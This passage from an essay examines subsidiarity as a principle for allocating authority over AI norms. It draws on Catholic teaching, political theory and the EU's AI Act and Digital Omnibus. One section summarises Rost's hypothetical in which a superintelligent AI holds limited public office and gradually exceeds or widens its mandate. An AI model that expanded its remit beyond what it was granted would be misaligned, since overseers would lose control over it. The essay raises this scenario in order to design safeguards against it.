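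These replies answer the charge of contradiction, but they are less effective against indeterminacy. In the invented example, everyone can accept that higher bodies should sometimes step in, but they disagree about whether this is one of those times. Watson's version makes the question harder to settle. Watson allows that subsidiarity may require decisions at levels higher than necessary, in which case necessity no longer sets the limit, and the limit depends instead on what flourishing consists of. Catholic teaching has a detailed account of flourishing, and people who share it may find the principle fairly definite, but AI norms also have to govern people who don't share it.

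### Companies as the highest level

The most prominent application of subsidiarity to AI is Leo XIV's (2026) *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal teaching letter) on AI that devotes five paragraphs to the principle. Leo begins with the usual presumption in favour of families, local communities and the organisations between them and the state. But he writes that in the digital revolution the highest level consists of the major economic and technological actors, "not the State", and that their platforms determine who gets access, what becomes visible and how people interact.

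Companies therefore may not impose these conditions from above, secretly and on their own. Leo wants independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and ways for people to seek redress. He also calls on states and transnational institutions to provide fair rules and safeguards, so that schools, local communities and associations have a voice in decisions about matters such as employment and data. Older Catholic teaching used subsidiarity largely to protect private associations from the state, but Leo uses it to call for state action against private companies.

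Leo's position is consistent if levels depend on actual power rather than legal rank. A company that sets the terms of daily life for people in a hundred countries is then at a higher level than most governments, and a government that restrains it is protecting the lower levels. Leo says explicitly that subsidiarity "does not justify the State's disengagement". He ties the principle to solidarity, people's shared responsibility for one another, and warns that without this link subsidiarity merely protects particular interests. In Follesdal's terms, that puts him well towards the person-promoting end.

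But the ranking is open to dispute. A developer could reply that it is a private association, that its customers chose to deal with it, and that a government that dictates its model's answers is doing what Pius XI condemned. The developer and Leo can agree on how many users the company has and how much it controls, but still disagree about units and levels, because they differ on whether those facts put the company above or below the state. Leo does not say how large a company has to be to count as the highest level, or which tasks belong to states and which to transnational institutions.

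On his reading, the developer could not decide alone, and without telling anyone, what happens when the teenager mentions self-harm. Her school would have a say, and there would be some way to complain. But Leo's paragraphs do not specify which government should write the rule, or what should happen if the school wants an alert and her parents do not.

### What theologians and engineers chose

Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Religious Values Into Design*, tested how people turn Catholic principles into software. They interviewed eight theologians with doctorates who specialised in Catholic social teaching, and eight software engineers with no strong religious affiliation and little or no knowledge of that teaching. They recruited participants by word of mouth and referrals, and all but one of the 16 lived in the United States. Each participant received a handout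 on six principles, along with seven designs for social media and five for language models. For each principle, the interviewer asked which designs the participant would choose and why. The researchers then counted the choices and grouped the reasons into themes.

For social media, all 16 participants connected subsidiarity with local communities rather than the global internet. For language models, six theologians and six engineers chose a design that lets users adjust a model's parameters. But five theologians and two engineers also chose a design that builds respect for human rights into the model. Four theologians and one engineer explained a choice about language models by citing what the researchers call the top-down dimension of subsidiarity, which includes technology companies' power and responsibility to align their models ethically. One theologian said, "I don't see subsidiarity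 simply as a value of decentralization", and argued that some values have to hold for the entire system.

The groups were small, and a gap of three people between them could easily be chance. The handout matters more here because it gave participants both sides of the principle before they chose anything. It defined subsidiarity by the formula Watson criticised, the lowest level possible and the highest level necessary, and added that higher governments should intervene when a problem requires it. The interviews are therefore weak evidence that people find both sides unprompted.

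The answers are compatible, since a company can set limits for everyone and let communities adjust the rest. But participants could pick as many designs as they liked, and nobody asked them what should happen when two designs conflict. If a community wanted to adjust its model in a way that weakened the built-in protection of rights, either the community or the company would have to give way. A participant who had picked both designs would need some further reason to choose between them.

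The researchers recruited a historian of Catholic social teaching by mistake. She seemed to understand the principles much as the theologians did, but for almost all of them she chose no designs. She explained that historians keep to a text's original context, whereas theologians treat it as living ideas that they can apply to new cases. Her interview suggests that people can agree on what a principle means and still disagree about whether it has any consequences for software.

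### A higher tier run by AI

The hardest case for the two-sided answer is also the most speculative. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligent AI system could legitimately hold a limited public office above national governments. The office might monitor existential risks or check that countries comply with a treaty. National and local governments would keep all other powers, people could suspend or dissolve the office, and its mandate would lapse unless they renewed it. Rost tests this idea, without proposing it, against six requirements of good government, including subsidiarity.

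Rost distinguishes two dimensions of subsidiarity. The allocative dimension places authority at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively, which supports giving the AI system a role in problems that existing institutions demonstrably can't handle. The other dimension is self-determination, the value that communities find in governing themselves even when someone else would do it better. This weighs against giving the system more work. Here subsidiarity supports opposite conclusions on the same facts, much as we would expect if the indeterminacy objection is right.

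Rost's solution is to keep the higher tier but limit its scope, and he describes three ways the limits could fail. Legislatures, seeing the system perform well, might voluntarily delegate more to it, one lawful step at a time. In a pandemic or a financial collapse, the system might exceed its mandate, do well, and receive approval afterwards. And because public problems are connected, a system good at spotting the connections could keep finding reasons to widen its remit. Rost suggests a different protection against each: a constitution that is hard to change, emergency rules written in advance, and an independent body to judge where the boundaries lie. He considers the problem difficult but thinks institutional design could solve it.

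This is a coherent two-sided position, but it depends on which escalation test the boundary judges apply. Rost requires "demonstrated incapacity" at the lower level before authority moves up. He then says that an AI system better than any human institution at nearly every task would trivially meet this condition for an ever-growing list of problems. That conclusion replaces the test of incapacity with a test of better performance. A town may run its library less well than a superintelligence would and still run it well. Under the incapacity test, the town keeps the library however capable the AI system becomes, whereas under the performance test it loses the library and eventually almost everything else.

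## Whether subsidiarity adds anything once the aims are fixed

Suppose the city, the nation and the international body in the example about fake videos agree on everything that subsidiarity leaves open: which bodies are candidates, what the escalation test is, and how much local values should count against cross-border harm. They can then score the candidates and find the winner without subsidiarity, because someone who had never heard of the principle would get the same answer from the same weights and facts.

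The superfluity objection is that subsidiarity adds nothing because other considerations fully determine the answer. It is stronger than the indeterminacy objection because it applies even when subsidiarity gives a definite answer. If defenders leave the aims open, people can use the principle to reach opposite conclusions. Defenders can avoid this by fixing the aims, but then they may no longer need the principle.

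### Da Silva's argument

The legal philosopher Michael Da Silva gives the most detailed version of the objection in *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers* (2023). He writes about how countries divide power among their own governments, such as those of provinces and cities, rather than about AI companies.

1. Some features make a body a candidate for authority. A province might qualify because its people share a culture and want to govern themselves. Da Silva calls the search for these features the "ontological" question.
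2. Which candidate should hold which power is a separate, "allocative" question. A city's people may share a culture too, in which case both bodies are candidates and neither has yet won any particular power.
3. A principle that answers the allocative question has to be specific enough to pick a body, and its picks have to seem acceptable in a liberal democracy. It should also explain at least a few of the ways in which real countries divide power. To count as subsidiarity, it must keep the presumption in favour of the closest body.
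4. Many versions of subsidiarity are not specific enough, because they don't settle which body is closest or whose people are most affected.
5. Versions that do settle this often give answers that few people would accept.
6. The remaining versions give specific and acceptable answers only by relying on an underlying interest, such as democratic control, local culture or local knowledge. Anyone who cares about that interest can appeal to it directly. Where it favours a larger body, a presumption for the smaller one is a mistake.

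Da Silva concludes that subsidiarity cannot stand alone as a principle for allocating authority within countries.

Da Silva illustrates the first two steps with language policy. A province and a city may have equally good claims to control it, both based on their people's right to govern themselves. Several scholars infer from such cases that anyone who gives powers to provinces should give them to cities too. Da Silva thinks the cases show only that both are the kind of body that could hold some authority.

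Suppose the province and the city each want to choose the language that chatbots in public offices reply in. Subsidiarity seems to favour the city. If the reason is that city officials know which languages residents speak, that local knowledge is already enough to justify letting the city choose, and subsidiarity adds nothing. But if the province's language is dying out and needs a common policy to survive, concern for local culture favours the province, and a presumption for the city works against that concern.

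Da Silva's other cases support the later steps. In one, a province owns a park inside a city, most visitors live in the suburbs, and someone has to decide whether to close the park to protect public health. Subsidiarity alone doesn't settle who is most affected. Crime is a clearer case. Crime rates are higher in cities and criminal law arguably affects city-dwellers most, but hardly anyone would give cities the first claim to write criminal law.

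A city may also know best where to put a testing centre during an epidemic. This is a reason to let the city choose the site, but not to give it control of public health, and the city may not always know best. Da Silva therefore distinguishes between issues, which are single decisions, and subjects, which are whole fields such as healthcare. He thinks arguments for local control justify it only for issues, at best. Similarly, a school may know how to word a chatbot's reply to its own pupils without knowing how AI models in general should respond to talk of self-harm.

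Da Silva draws his practical evidence from Canadian courts. In their most famous case mentioning subsidiarity, judges upheld a town's pesticide restrictions, but they did so because the restrictions fell within a valid provincial law. A later case concerned a federal emissions standard. Everyone agreed that the provinces could set their own standards, but several had chosen not to. Alberta's Court of Appeal invoked subsidiarity against the federal law, but the Supreme Court upheld the law without directly addressing the subsidiarity arguments. Under the Supreme Court's test, provinces count as unable to deal with a problem if one province's refusal to cooperate would defeat the others' efforts and do grave harm outside its borders. Da Silva infers that any presumption in favor of the provinces is very weak, and he doubts that one exists.

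One of Da Silva's examples is awkward for the objection. Appeals to subsidiarity strengthened Indigenous communities' claims to make their own rules on matrimonial property in place of federal ones. He welcomes this but regrets that the communities needed the term, because self-determination and human rights already supported them. He may be right about what justified their claims, but appealing to subsidiarity still added something in practice.

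The argument also works by elimination, so it might not apply to a version of subsidiarity that nobody has yet proposed. Da Silva grants that the argument would lose force if every rival principle had the same faults. According to Da Silva and Weinstock, the theorist Colin Rowe thinks the main rivals do fail, including the all-affected principle and a general preference for the centre. Rowe would give a power to a group only if the group requires it for specified needs and has an active, shared understanding of the subject. This test drops the presumption in favour of smaller units and adds none in favour of larger ones. Da Silva doesn't favour centralisation either, and thinks his argument also undermines the rule that federal law always prevails where federal and provincial powers overlap.

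### Latimer's attack on the local presumption

One can accept Da Silva's argument and still think that local control is often a good idea for reasons other than subsidiarity. The political theorist Trevor Latimer goes further. His *Against Subsidiarity* (2018) attacks the presumption in favor of local control itself, at least in the form associated with the European Union. *Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups*, a later paper by Da Silva, cites Latimer for the conclusion that arguments from economic efficiency, democracy and liberty all fail to establish that presumption.

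The democratic argument is that a person's vote has more influence in a smaller electorate. But the vote matters little if the electorate can't control what happens to it. Barber makes this point about states so small that other states or powerful private actors effectively control them.

The argument from liberty is that local bodies can resist a tyrannical centre if citizens are loyal to them. Da Silva notes that this requires a few fairly strong units, since dividing power among too many would leave none able to resist. This favours provinces over towns, so it doesn't support a presumption for the most local body. The argument from efficiency depends on facts that change, so nobody can settle it once for a whole constitution.

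Latimer later extended the attack to localism in general in *Small Isn't Beautiful*. In Front Porch Republic's *Small Isn’t Beautiful?* (2024), a self-described localist interviewed Latimer after a colleague had urged fellow localists to read the book. In a passage that America Magazine quotes, Latimer writes of localism that "its drawbacks are endemic, it fails to work in most cases". If that is true, a presumption in favor of the local is wrong more often than right, which is worse than being superfluous. But this is a very broad empirical claim, and whether it holds would depend heavily on what counts as a case and as failure.

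Latimer has also proposed a version of subsidiarity worth keeping, in which people without a voice in a decision would have a right to make a formal claim to be heard. The fifteen-year-old could use it to object to a rule that chatbots must alert parents, whichever body was writing the rule. But this right would not determine which body should write the rule.

### What the defenders keep

Follesdal defends subsidiarity but concedes much of this, holding that the principle leads to specific conclusions only when people have already settled the ultimate objectives. For example, subsidiarity may justify both the European Union's treaties and the European Convention on Human Rights, but it can't resolve the tension between them when the treaties give priority to market freedoms and the Convention to human rights. The principle therefore cannot act as a "meta-authority" that settles conflicts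 between authorities. Someone with authority would first have to specify and rank the objectives.

But the superfluity objection is aimed at the cases that Follesdal keeps, where the aims are fixed. On Follesdal's account, subsidiarity adds a burden of argument in these cases, which falls on whoever wants to centralise. In an essay that Da Silva and Weinstock summarise, Follesdal gives the principle qualified support because it can "nudge" officials into justifying their use of power more publicly and more stringently. Follesdal's reservation is that talk of subsidiarity can also hide the values that should guide a decision.

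Yann Allard-Tremblay's *Divide and Rule Better* (2017) makes the more ambitious epistemic claim that giving power by default to the lowest competent unit helps a society reach sounder decisions. Da Silva replies that local governments often don't know how their decisions affect people elsewhere, and that where they do know best, their knowledge, rather than subsidiarity, is the reason to let them decide.

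Barber instead defends subsidiarity as an answer to a question that voters cannot settle by voting, namely who belongs to the group that decides. If a region wants to secede, the result may depend on whether the region votes or the whole country does, and a vote on that question would need an electorate of its own. Barber would draw the boundaries of democratic units so that the people a decision affects can take part in it. There can't be a new unit for every decision, because people can probably engage with only three or four before they become apathetic or lose track of who is responsible for what. Units can also be too large. In the nineteenth century, some in Britain called for an imperial parliament with members from across the empire. Barber thinks this would have been unjust, since people in England and India, for example, shared too few political issues to justify a single legislature.

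This principle adds something, but by largely giving up the presumption in favour of the local. Barber's version favours whichever workable unit contains the affected people and gives smaller groups no automatic priority, which makes it close to the rival all-affected principle. It is also hard to apply to an AI model with users all over the world, because a world electorate for chatbots would have the same fault as the imperial parliament. Somebody would have to decide how much participation to give up for a forum that works, and Barber's principle doesn't determine how much.

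Barber would apply subsidiarity only to divisions of power among governments. In *Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups* (2025), Da Silva argues that the principle fails as a guide to dividing powers within a constitution but still has a role between the state and groups such as churches, unions and professional bodies. He would first ask whether the group has a valid claim to authority, how far the claim extends, and whether the group can fulfil the purpose that justifies it. If it can, the presumption is that the state should stay out, though a weighty enough outside consideration can override this. If it can't, another body that would do better has a stronger case for stepping in.

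Suppose a bar association decides whether lawyers may enter clients' secrets into a chatbot, and a legislature wants to write the rule itself. The legislature would have to show that the association was failing to protect clients, or that something else, such as national security, outweighed the association's claim. Da Silva admits that his approach relies on deeper values too, and that more work is needed to establish which groups have valid claims. He still thinks that placing this burden on the state contributes something distinct to moral thinking.

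If a burden adds something when a legislature confronts a bar association, it is not obvious why it would add nothing when a national government confronts a city. Da Silva replies that constitutions fix powers for long periods, whereas subsidiarity calls for continual reassessment, and that in practice the presumption for local government is usually overcome. These are good reasons to doubt that constitutions apply the burden well, but they don't show that a burden cannot affect who gets to decide.

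### When a burden of argument changes the result

Suppose a state government and its schools disagree about who should decide how school chatbots respond to pupils in distress. They share a single aim, that as few pupils as possible come to harm. Let *p* be the probability, on the available evidence, that one state rule would achieve this better than the schools' own rules.

With no presumption, the state gets the decision if *p* is above 50 per cent. A presumption for the schools raises that threshold, say to 75 per cent. An equally strong presumption for the state would lower it to 25 per cent, because the schools would have to show a 75 per cent chance that their own rules were better.

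| Evidence | *p* | Presumption for schools | No presumption | Presumption for state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favours schools | 10% | Schools | Schools | Schools |
| Weakly favours schools | 40% | Schools | Schools | State |
| Weakly favours state | 60% | Schools | State | State |
| Strongly favours state | 90% | State | State | State |

The presumption makes no difference in the top and bottom rows. In the middle rows it can change who decides, even though the aim and the evidence stay the same. If *p* is exactly 50 per cent, the parties get no answer without a presumption. So the superfluity objection is wrong if it means a presumption can never matter once people agree on the aims. Many disputes about AI norms probably belong in the middle rows, because companies change their products faster than researchers can study the effects.

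A critic can still ask where the 75 per cent came from. One way to derive it is from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that wrongly imposing a state rule is *r* times as bad as wrongly leaving the decision with the schools. The expected cost of imposing the rule is then (1 − *p*) × *r*, and the expected cost of leaving it to the schools is *p* × 1. The state should act if *p* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *r*, which works out as:

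*p* > *r* / (1 + *r*)

If *r* is 3, the threshold is 75 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, *r* is 1, so the threshold is 50 per cent and there is no presumption. If *r* is one third, the threshold is 25 per cent, which is a presumption in favour of the state. One might set *r* high because a bad state rule fails in every school at once, is slow to repeal, and leaves no school with a different rule for comparison, or low because some schools would do nothing and a pupil could die as a result.

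This gives the critic a good reply. The threshold depends on how far a mistake would spread and how hard it would be to reverse, and "subsidiarity" only names the result. Someone who has already estimated *p* and *r* doesn't need a further presumption, and adding one would count the same reasons twice.

But legislators and regulators rarely have such estimates, and they make too many decisions to produce one for each. They need a default, and a presumption in favour of local decisions is sensible wherever mistaken centralisation is usually worse than mistaken decentralisation. This is plausibly true of a chatbot's tone or the topics a school lets it discuss, but much less plausibly of instructions for making a biological weapon, because one permissive community could endanger everyone else. A single presumption covering all AI norms is therefore hard to defend, though narrower ones may be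 reasonable.

A burden of argument helps much less when people disagree about aims. Suppose everyone accepts that the state's rule would prevent more self-harm, and that the schools' rules would leave more pupils willing to confide in someone. The state and the schools disagree only about which matters more. A presumption would still give the decision to the schools, but it would treat a disagreement about values as if the state had failed to prove a fact. The state could not meet the burden by collecting more evidence.

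### The presumption of innocence

A presumption can rest on deeper values without being redundant. The presumption of innocence is not evidence about whether the defendant committed the crime, but it settles what happens if the jury is unsure and makes the prosecution produce the evidence, so few people would call it superfluous. It also rests on the belief that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If we read that as setting *r* at 10, the jury should convict only if it is at least 10/11, or about 91 per cent, sure. The sixth step of Da Silva's argument therefore needs more support if it depends only on the fact that subsidiarity rests on deeper values.

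The comparison also weakens his evidence from Canada. Courts in many countries convict most defendants, yet the presumption of innocence still exists there. Likewise, courts could rule against the local presumption in most cases and it could still have an effect. To find out whether it does, we would need to know which central laws governments narrowed, or never proposed, because they could not justify them. Even if localism usually fails, as Latimer claims, a default that is wrong more often than right can be worth having if the rarer mistake it prevents is bad enough.

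However, the presumption of innocence works as well as it does because criminal law defines in advance what the prosecution must prove, sets the standard of proof, leaves no doubt about who the defendant is, and gives a court the authority to end the case. Subsidiarity provides none of this. In the teenager's case, her parents, her school and the developer could each claim to be the local body that subsidiarity's presumption protects.

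A legislature could set the missing aim, standard of proof and judge for one kind of decision at a time. For example, it could let schools set the alert rules for their own chatbots unless a named regulator finds, on published evidence, that a common rule would probably prevent more self-harm. The presumption would then affect who decides, but the legislature would have made those other three choices itself.

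## How subsidiarity has worked in European Union law, including AI law

The European Union supplies much of what subsidiarity usually lacks. Its treaties name the levels of government to compare and put the escalation test in writing. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has to justify its proposals under that test, and a court can hear complaints. The rule has bound EU lawmakers for more than thirty years, the longest practical trial of subsidiarity as binding law. If the principle can settle who holds authority, the EU's record should contain some evidence of it.

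### The treaty test

The Maastricht Treaty's test is now in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union. It has two conditions, which the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* calls necessity and added value. Member states must be unable to achieve the action's objectives well enough themselves, and the Union must be able to achieve them better because of the action's scale or effects. The necessity condition now expressly covers regional and local as well as national government. Because both conditions must hold, member states keep a job they can do well enough, even if the Union would do it better.

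But the treaty gives no measure of "sufficiently", and the necessity condition is tested against the aims of the proposed action, which the Commission drafts. Suppose the Commission wants every country to have the same rule for chatbots. No country can achieve that alone, so the condition is automatically met. If the Commission wanted only to keep children safe, each country could at least try to do that alone.

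Member states can also lose a shared power more easily than they can regain it. In shared fields, which include the internal market and consumer protection, they may legislate only to the extent that the Union has not. They regain the power only when the Union decides to stop exercising it.

### The early warning system

Since the Treaty of Lisbon came into force in 2009, national parliaments have been able to object to a proposal before it becomes law.

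1. Each national parliament receives the draft law and has eight weeks to respond.
2. A parliament, or one chamber of it, that thinks the draft breaches subsidiarity can send a "reasoned opinion" explaining why. Every country has two votes, which its two chambers share if it has two. With 27 member states, that makes 54 votes.
3. If the reasoned opinions carry a third of the votes (18 of 54), they trigger a "yellow card". For police and criminal justice cooperation a quarter is enough. The Commission must then review the draft, but it may keep, amend or withdraw it as long as it gives reasons.
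4. If they carry a majority (28 of 54) and the Commission still keeps its draft, they trigger an "orange card" under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The EU's own lawmakers must then consider the objection. They can reject the draft on this ground by a vote of 55 per cent of the governments in the Council or a majority of votes cast in the European Parliament.

National parliaments can therefore make the Commission explain itself, but they have no veto. The European Parliament's resolution of 27 November 2025, *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity*, records 577 "subsidiarity checks and reasoned opinions", three yellow cards and no orange cards since 2009.

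| Yellow card | Proposal | What the Commission did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rules on strikes and other collective action in the single market | Withdrew it | No law |
| 2013 | A European Public Prosecutor's Office | Kept it | 20 member states went ahead without the others in 2017 |
| 2016 | New rules for workers whose employers post them to another country | Kept it | Became law in 2018 |

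Even the one withdrawal is doubtful evidence for the principle, because the Commission denied that the proposal had breached subsidiarity. It may have judged that a law with so many opponents was not worth pursuing. On posted workers, the Commission answered that sending staff across a border is transnational by definition. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether two countries could have dealt with the matter between themselves.

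The resolution attributes the small number of cards to secretive lawmaking, poor knowledge of the EU's procedures and lack of time, not to indifference among national parliaments. A conference of their EU committees has asked for ten weeks instead of eight to review proposals, and for a yellow card to require a quarter of the votes. These changes would probably produce more yellow cards, but the Commission could still keep its proposals.

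Parliaments also disagree about what they are checking. The treaty has a separate principle of proportionality, under which EU action must not go further than its aims require. Miettinen and Tervo, in *Subsidiarity, judicial review and national parliaments after Lisbon*, point out that it is unclear whether a subsidiarity check should cover proportionality. They note, for example, that the Finnish and Swedish parliaments have similar interests but take very different approaches to sending reasoned opinions. The written test and fixed procedure have evidently not removed the indeterminacy.

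### Why the Court has never annulled a law on this ground

Once a law has passed, a member state can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul it for breaching subsidiarity. Miettinen and Tervo found no annulments on this ground through 2016, and a working paper for the European Parliament found none up to 2021. According to the 2025 resolution, the early warning system has led to only two court cases, and the judges found no violation in either.

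In August 2024 the French National Assembly challenged the EU's regulation on asylum and migration management. This was the first such action by a national parliament. Sixty deputies, about a tenth of the Assembly, were enough to start it. The European Parliament's account of the case mentions no ruling.

This record has three plausible explanations: subsidiarity has no content, judges defer to lawmakers, or the principle has its effect before a law reaches court.

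The legal scholar Gareth Davies, whom Miettinen and Tervo quote, comes close to saying that subsidiarity is an empty principle. Davies argues that the EU's internal market powers are powers to create uniformity. Once the Union announces an internal market aim, the member states plainly cannot achieve it alone, and subsidiarity stops mattering. On this view, subsidiarity's main use is "presenting a centralizing polity in a decentralizing light". This is a legal version of the superfluity objection, since the choice of aim already determines which level of government should act.

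Davies is persuasive about laws whose real purpose is uniformity, but judges can ask what uniformity is for before accepting it as an aim. Davies has proposed that the Court ask whether a measure is important enough to justify its effect on the member states, and another scholar, Robert Schütze, wants it to ask whether a law restricts national autonomy unnecessarily. Either question would give subsidiarity some content, so its emptiness seems to come partly from how the Court reads the treaty.

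The Court has mostly declined to ask such questions. In 1994 the legal scholar A. G. Toth predicted that it would look only for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a patent excess of discretion, and Miettinen and Tervo call this prediction remarkably prescient. In the 2010 Vodafone case, the Court upheld EU limits on mobile roaming charges. It treated the Commission's impact assessment (a study of a proposal's likely effects) as relevant evidence, but gave little sign that it would question such a study. An adviser to the Court wrote that judges were not replacing the legislature's judgment but "simply compelling it to take subsidiarity seriously".

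In a 2016 case about tobacco rules, the Court applied a similar standard. It asked whether lawmakers had been entitled to think, on the basis of a detailed statement, that the Union could achieve the aim better. Lawmakers can be entitled to a view that is wrong, so a court this deferential would annul no laws even if some did breach the principle. Deference therefore explains the Court's behaviour better than the claim that the principle is empty, but it doesn't tell us how many laws a stricter court would have struck down. The 2021 working paper proposed what would in effect be a test of this, giving these cases to a separate chamber of presidents of national constitutional courts. Those judges might well favour finding breaches.

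The most favourable explanation for the lack of annulments is that subsidiarity takes effect while laws are still being drafted. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) describes how officials assess subsidiarity in impact assessments for important proposals, which an independent board then reviews. For instance, the Commission justified a proposal on information services for river transport by pointing out that more than 75 per cent of inland navigation in the EU crosses a border, though the Swedish parliament still sent a reasoned opinion against it. If officials drop their weakest ideas at this stage, only well-founded laws reach the Court, and the lack of annulments is a sign of success.

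As with the Canadian courts, the evidence is hard to find because it lies in drafts that officials abandoned or changed, and abandoned drafts seldom leave a public record. The European Parliament found little evidence that the Commission significantly changes its proposals after reasoned opinions. This counts against the early warning system more than against the Commission's internal checks, which happen before national parliaments see a proposal. National parliaments seldom argue about which level of government should act. Only 14 of the 252 opinions they sent the Commission in 2024 were reasoned opinions.

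The Court's deference probably explains most of its record on subsidiarity. The principle could still shape a proposal before the Commission publishes it, but only if someone compares action at different levels of government by then. The published documents show whether anyone did so for the EU's recent changes to AI law.

### The AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 sets common rules for AI systems across the Union. Its legal basis is the internal market power that Davies criticises. One of its final recitals (the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law) applies Article 5(3) almost word for word, stating that member states cannot sufficiently achieve the Act's aims and that the Union can achieve them better because of the action's scale or effects.

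The Commission gave fuller reasons when it proposed the Act in 2021. It argued that AI can be part of any product or service that circulates in Europe, and that a patchwork of national rules would hamper trade and fail to protect people's safety and rights across the Union. The argument about trade is open to Davies's charge of circularity. The argument about protection is better, because a company could sell an unsafe system from a country with lax rules to people in all the others. That is a good reason for common minimum standards, but it doesn't show who should enforce them.

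The AI Act gave the Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform many different tasks. National authorities were to supervise most of the systems that companies build with these models. The Commission's AI Office could also supervise a system if the same company had developed both the system and the underlying model, but the Act did not expressly make that power exclusive.

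### How the Digital Omnibus moved supervision

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that mainly delayed and simplified the AI Act. The Commission also proposed "centralising oversight over a large number of AI systems" in the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. A burden of justification ought to matter most when an institution asks for more authority for itself, as the Commission did here.

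The proposal, which Estonia's Government Office (Riigikantselei) circulated to ministries in *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), gives a two-sentence justification. It notes that the Union adopted the AI Act and concludes that "amendments to that Regulation need to be made at EU level". Only the Union can amend an EU law, but that does not explain why this amendment should take supervision away from national authorities. The same justification would equally support an amendment that left supervision where it was or gave national authorities more of it.

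The Commission also did not prepare an impact assessment, the stage at which subsidiarity is supposed to influence a proposal early. A staff working document discussed the reasons for the amendments and their likely savings. The Commission described the amendments as technical and saw no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Yet leaving the national authorities in charge was an obvious alternative to giving the AI Office exclusive power. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was making far-reaching changes through a fast procedure meant for technical amendments, contrary to subsidiarity and proportionality. Its main concern was weaker protection for consumers and their data.

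National parliaments did not object much on this point either. The Czech Senate's *Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2026) criticised plans to drop a registration requirement and weaken companies' duty to train their staff in AI. The Polish Senate's opinion of the same title (2026), written by its EU affairs committee, warned against sacrificing fundamental rights to competitiveness. Despite their title, neither opinion discussed subsidiarity or the AI Office. The Portuguese Parliament, the Romanian Senate, the Italian Senate, the Czech Chamber of Deputies and the Dutch Senate also sent opinions. But the European Parliament's resolution adopting the law, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), lists no reasoned opinion among the documents Parliament considered. Such resolutions normally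 list them, so there were probably none.

Some parliaments worked through their own governments instead. The Dutch government (2026) reserved its position in the negotiations until it had met its Senate on 17 March, because the Senate had asked for time to examine the proposals. Estonia sent its comments subject to a similar reservation (Council of the EU, *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026). Because governments vote in the Council, a parliament may well achieve more by holding its government back than by writing a letter that the Commission can set aside. Governments were still discussing the AI Office's exclusive powers during these talks.

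The final law is the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its rules on the AI Office have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. These rules divide supervision under the AI Act roughly as follows.

| What needs supervising | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
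| A developer's own chatbot, built on its own general-purpose model | AI Office |
| An AI system inside a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A homework app that an unrelated company builds on the developer's model | National authority |
| A school's use of the chatbot or the app | National authority |
| A developer's own system for critical infrastructure, or for a product such as a toy or medical device | National authority |
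| Certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide, and systems for the administration of justice | National authority |

Suppose the fifteen-year-old lives in Lisbon. If she confides in the developer's own chatbot, the AI Office checks whether the developer has complied with the AI Act. If she types the same words into the homework app, a Portuguese authority checks the company that made the app, even if both products run on the same model. Which regulator is responsible depends on who built the product, not on how well Portugal could protect her.

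### Whether subsidiarity constrained the change

Someone who applied both conditions of Article 5(3) could reasonably have concluded that the Union should take over, through the AI Office. A few companies' chatbots serve all 27 EU countries, and separate national investigations of the same product would duplicate work and might reach conflicting results. The Commission had also found that countries were late in designating their authorities.

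But the reasons in the final law address only one of the conditions. The European Parliament and Council of the EU justify the AI Office's exclusive power by the need for coherence, clarity and effectiveness, and by the reach and impact of the systems. These are reasons to think the Union would do better, but they don't show that national authorities could not do the job sufficiently. The delays might have shown this, but the law cites them mainly as a reason to postpone other rules. The delays could also be a reason to help national authorities, which is the duty that gave subsidiarity its name. The Commission estimated that its new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, but did not compare this with the cost of supporting national authorities.

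None of the law's 47 recitals mentions subsidiarity. A court would probably not annul the law for this omission, because judges also consider a law's context, which here includes the AI Act's statement on subsidiarity. The principle did not visibly constrain the shift, and it supplied wording only for the Commission's proposal.

The list of exceptions is the best evidence that subsidiarity had some influence, though negotiators seem to have applied the principle without naming it. National authorities keep supervision of certain systems, in particular where there is "specific sectoral supervision". A country with a competent financial regulator can already supervise a bank's AI system sufficiently, so the necessity condition fails and the power remains with national authorities.

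Other explanations fit the exceptions just as well. The law also aims to avoid overlap between regulators, and even a wholly centralised state with a specialist banking regulator would have that reason to keep AI generalists from supervising banks. Governments also guard their control of police, borders and courts, whatever principle they cite. The exceptions follow subject matter, so a national authority cannot keep supervision of the developer's chatbot by proving its expertise. The exceptions do show that the concerns behind subsidiarity had some influence. To show that the principle itself mattered, we would need evidence that negotiators relied on it or would have drawn the exceptions more narrowly without it.

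Another part of the law looks more like self-restraint. It removes some of the Commission's powers to set uniform conditions, on the ground that the Union should adopt these "only where strictly necessary". For example, the Commission can no longer impose a single template for companies' plans for monitoring high-risk AI systems after sale, and will publish a voluntary one instead. However, the stated benefit is more flexibility for companies, so the change moves authority from the Commission to AI providers rather than to member states.

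National authorities still have a role in cases that have passed to the AI Office. The Office must notify them before it restricts or withdraws a system in their market. If a national authority suspects that a company under the Office's supervision has broken the rules, it can ask the Office to look into it. The request must set out the facts, the provisions at issue and the reasons for suspicion. The Office must say within four months whether it intends to act, and give reasons if it does not. This reverses the burden of argument under subsidiarity, because the lower body, rather than the higher one, has to make the case for the higher one to act. If the Office declines, the national authority cannot enforce the AI Act against the company itself.

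## The objection that overlapping authorities blur accountability and leave gaps

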